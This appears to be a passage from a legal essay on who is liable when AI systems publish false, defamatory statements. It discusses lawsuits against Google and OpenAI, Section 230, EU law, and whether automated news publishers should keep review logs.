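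Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general. The government had never sued it. Google's AI Overview, a summary that appears with search results, cited sources, but the complaint says none of them contained the claim. One customer withdrew from a $150,000 contract. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), the case is considerably stronger than some earlier ones because the company appears to have evidence of lost business and not to be a public figure. In January 2026 a federal judge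 sent the case back to state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements he attributes to its AI tools, including false accusations of sexual assault. Google did not claim the statements were true. It argued that he had misused the tools to make them "hallucinate" and had not named anyone who was misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*). The judge let the case continue on 24 July 2026 (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

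That ruling settles little about liability, because at this stage Delaware judges assume the allegations are true and ask only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win. Starbuck alleged that false statements about him had reached 2,843,917 users, a figure that came from Google's AI. Google objected that he was relying on a system he accused of constantly making things up. The objection is reasonable, and Google's server logs, if it kept them, could show who received each statement and which prompts produced it. But the logs would not cover every tool. According to Particle News, Google pointed out that one of them, Gemma, is an open model distinct from its Gemini app. If someone ran Gemma on their own computer, Google would have no log of the conversation.

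The author James Keene is suing Google in Illinois over AI Overviews that said he was serving a life sentence. A judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene says Google apologised privately for an "unknown error" after he complained in 2025, but he lists further false statements from as late as September 2026.

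The two newest suits in the June count are the most similar to the example site's work, because they concern summaries of official documents. Sergii Grybniak says that AI tools from Google and X turned a regulator's fraud allegations into a court's finding of fraud. The court had ruled against him only for selling unregistered securities. A pipeline could make the same error by changing "the committee will examine a complaint about the roofer" to "the committee upheld a complaint about the roofer". A stored copy of the committee's report would expose the error.

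OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* in Georgia in May 2025. According to Adams, the court had evidence of how the recipient came to read ChatGPT's false answer, and it concluded that a reasonable reader in that position could not have believed the answer. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false.

A German court was tougher on Google. In a preliminary ruling, the Munich Regional Court held the company directly responsible for AI Overviews that falsely linked two publishers to scams (UTS, 2026). Search engines usually have some protection because they send users to pages they do not control. But the court saw the overviews as more than a list of links, and Google had not corrected them after a cease-and-desist letter, according to ASIS International. Each breach of the injunction could cost Google up to €250,000, according to PPC Land.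 Google was contesting the ruling in June (So, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026). In Canada, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has sued Google over a summary that falsely called him a sex offender and led to him losing a concert (OECD, *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation*, 2026).

### Fault when no person chose the words

In an American court, the roofer would have to prove fault as well as falsehood. As a private person, she would usually need to show at least negligence, meaning that the publisher did not take reasonable care. A public figure has to prove "actual malice," which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) points out that the knowledge or recklessness must be the company's, not the AI's. Adams explains that the plaintiff must also trace that knowledge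 or recklessness to the people in the company responsible for the publication.

Nobody at the example site knew about the accusation before publication, because nobody had read it. If a public figure sued, the company could therefore be better off than a newspaper whose editor had read the article and doubted it. The plaintiff might still show recklessness if the checking program had repeatedly warned of mixed-up names and managers had ignored the warnings, but only a log would reveal this.

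Once someone complains, the company can no longer say that nobody knew. Starbuck says he sent notices to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 statements. Adams left open whether that department includes the people responsible for the AI's output. The example site should therefore log who read each complaint, what they did about it and which statements it identified. It should also check whether the pipeline has repeated the accusation in other articles.

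Negligence fits an automated publisher better than actual malice because a court can examine the system instead of a state of mind. It can ask whether a careful company would have let its system make accusations about named people without a human check. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, American law professors, argued in 2024 that the law should treat AI programs as risky agents without intentions and judge the people who use them by objective standards. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

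In Germany, a court can order a publisher to stop repeating a false statement without finding the publisher at fault, but it normally has to find fault to award damages. The Munich court could therefore issue its injunction without deciding what anyone at Google knew.

Google argues in the American cases that its warnings about possible mistakes stop reasonable users from taking AI answers as fact. Adams would not rule on this without evidence of which warnings each user had seen, and Keene's judge also treated the presence of a disclaimer as a disputed fact. A news site would find the argument harder to make, since people read news to learn facts. The site would also need to prove what was on the page at the time, so it should store the label and any warning with each version of an article.

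### Does Section 230 protect AI output?

Section 230, an American law from 1996, protects online services and their users from being held liable as the publisher of information supplied by "another information content provider". That term covers anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. American hosts therefore have strong protection, generally even after a complaint. Goldman's *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon* describes a ruling that barred claims against three companies because one of their users had created all of the content.

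With AI output, the dispute is over who the content provider is. Supporters of immunity argue that the user writes the prompt and that the model draws on other people's texts, much as a search engine does when it shows an extract from a page. But an extract repeats words that someone else wrote, and no page contained the claim that this roofer had a conviction. Volokh and Bambauer, in *Can AI Libel You?*, argue that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. That reading is more convincing for an invented statement, because the company's own system at least partly created it. It is less certain for a summary that accurately repeats a false claim from a website. The ruling in Starbuck's suit does not help settle the question, because Google's three arguments for dismissal did not include Section 230.

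If the example site were American, it could argue that the model provider was the "other" content provider and that the site merely posted the text. This would probably fail, because the site wrote the instructions and selected the sources. The syndication partner would have a better chance of immunity. In *Blumenthal v. Drudge* (1998), a federal court held that AOL was immune from liability for a gossip column it had paid for and distributed but not written. The roofer might then have no claim against the best-known publication that carried the accusation.

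### When an EU host has to act

Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for material that a customer stores if the host does not know the material is illegal, or acts promptly once it does. It can lose this protection if it fails to act promptly after a complaint makes it aware of illegal material. Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor customers. The news company cannot use the Article 6 protection for its own articles.

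A complaint gives the host knowledge under Article 16 only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The roofer's bare statement that she has no conviction might not be enough, since the host cannot check it. She would have a better case if the article linked to its sources and she could show that the old report was about someone with a different date of birth.

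### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products even without proof of negligence, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so the directive could cover the example site's pipeline.

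Its rules on evidence would help someone who cannot see the company's log. Under Article 9, a claimant who shows that her claim is plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

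However, the directive covers only a few kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless people use it only for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for professional purposes

Reputational harm by itself therefore falls outside the directive. The roofer's cancelled contract does too, because the directive's recitals exclude pure economic loss. If the accusation caused medically diagnosed depression, she could claim for that and possibly, under national law, for the non-material losses that resulted from it.

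The recitals also state that information is not a product, which would be another obstacle for her. In *Krone* (2021), under the old directive, a woman hurt her foot by following a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on it for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The roofer could reply that her claim concerns software that confused two people, not the text of an article. It is unclear whether a court would accept the distinction.

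The presumption for withheld evidence may not apply to an operator that never kept a log, because Article 9 covers evidence that the defendant has at its disposal. The roofer would then have to rely on the presumption for excessive difficulty, or on other laws. National defamation law directly covers harm to her reputation. EU data protection law requires personal data to be accurate and allows compensation for non-material damage, though countries can exempt journalism from many of its rules.

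### Four proposals and an anonymous operator

Now suppose a stranger uses an open-weight model to publish the same accusation on an anonymous blog. Its developer has released the model's trained parameters, so anyone can run it on their own computer. No AI company would have a log of the prompts or know that the blog exists.

Strict responsibility would make operators pay for false and damaging statements however careful they had been. The roofer would not have to argue about the company's review process when the company holds all the evidence, and the cost of errors would fall on whoever decided to publish 400 articles a day. But operators would also be discouraged from publishing true accusations they might struggle to prove. American states could not adopt the rule for most news, because the Supreme Court held in *Gertz* (1974) that they may not impose liability for defamation without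 fault. The rule would also achieve nothing against the anonymous blogger until someone identified them.

Compulsory registration would create an official list linking each agent's identifier to its operator, which could clear up cases like Daily News. But a person who wanted to defame someone would not register, and a host cannot easily distinguish an unregistered agent from a human blogger. The registered operator could also be a company with no money. In July 2026, Delaware officials unveiled a plan for a legal structure that would give corporate personhood to autonomously run firms, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The roofer could sue such a firm but might collect nothing unless the law also required it to hold assets or insurance.

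Requiring hosts to trace operators has the best chance of reaching the blogger, because even someone who runs a model at home needs somewhere to publish, as MJ Rathbun's operator needed GitHub. Article 30 of the Digital Services Act already requires online marketplaces to collect traders' names, addresses and identification and make their best efforts to check them. In *Russmedia* (2025), the Court of Justice also required a classified-advertising site to verify who was placing an advertisement that contained sensitive personal data.

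The blogger could evade a tracing duty by using a host in another country or a stolen identity. Every honest critic of a mayor would still have to trust their host with their name. Judges can protect such critics, but this takes time. MLRC's *Digital Review September 2025* (2025) describes users who had criticised American immigration raids and challenged subpoenas to Meta. A judge ordered Meta not to comply while the challenge continued. The roofer might have to wait for a similar dispute to end before she learned whom to sue.

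A presumption against operators who keep no logs would close the gap in Article 9. The European Commission proposed a partial version in its 2022 AI Liability Directive but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have let courts presume a breach of duty when a company withheld evidence about a high-risk AI system, a category that would not normally have included a news pipeline.

For news, if a company has no record of a review, the court should presume only that nobody reviewed the article. An honest publisher could rebut this with an email or an editor's testimony. Presuming that the accusation was false would go too far, because it would punish publishers of accurate reports for poor bookkeeping. It would also conflict with *Hepps* (1986), in which the US Supreme Court made private plaintiffs prove falsity when they sue the media over matters of public concern. The narrower presumption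 would again have no effect on the anonymous blogger until someone identified them.

The narrow presumption looks like the best of the four options for named businesses, since it puts little burden on anyone who keeps a log. In the case of the anonymous blog, quick removal by the host would help the roofer more than any of the four.

### Blaming the reviewer, or keeping nothing

A log can lead people to blame the wrong person. In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. An editor with two minutes for each article is in that position. The American requirement to trace actual malice to individuals could make her more likely to be blamed, because hers may be the only name in the record. Her employer would normally have to pay for her mistake, but it could dismiss her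 and leave the workload unchanged.

A nominal reviewer can even protect the company. If she glanced at the article and honestly believed it, a public figure who sued would struggle to prove that anyone knew it was false. The log should therefore also name the people who set the number of articles, decided how many editors to employ and received the editors' warnings about the workload. Adams described the creation and management of AI tools as "certainly a team effort", and a log that named only one person would leave out most of the people involved.

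A lawyer might advise the site to keep as few records as possible, because an operator that never records its checking program's warnings leaves less for a plaintiff to find. When the voting-machine company Dominion sued Fox News, internal messages showed that people at Fox had doubted claims it was broadcasting. Fox settled in 2023 for $787.5 million. In *St. Amant* (1968), the Supreme Court acknowledged the complaint that its test for recklessness "puts a premium on ignorance".

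Deleting records during a dispute is risky. In 2023 a federal judge decided to sanction Google for failing to preserve employees' chats in a case about its app store, according to *Judge* (2023), from the legal news service Mealey's. But the duty to preserve evidence generally begins when a company can expect a lawsuit, and does not require anyone to create a log beforehand. The example site could therefore be safer in court if it had never kept a log than if it deleted one after the roofer's complaint.

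Some incentives favour keeping records. A company accused of publishing without checking needs proof that it checked, and Google would need its prompt logs to show that Starbuck manipulated its tools. Insurers and syndication partners could also refuse to deal with operators that keep no logs. Legislators could limit damages for a publisher that kept a full log and corrected the error promptly, as some American states already do when a newspaper publishes a timely retraction. A publisher whose log contained a false entry, such as the "approved" beside the roofer's article, would have to lose that benefit, or it would profit from recording reviews that never happened.
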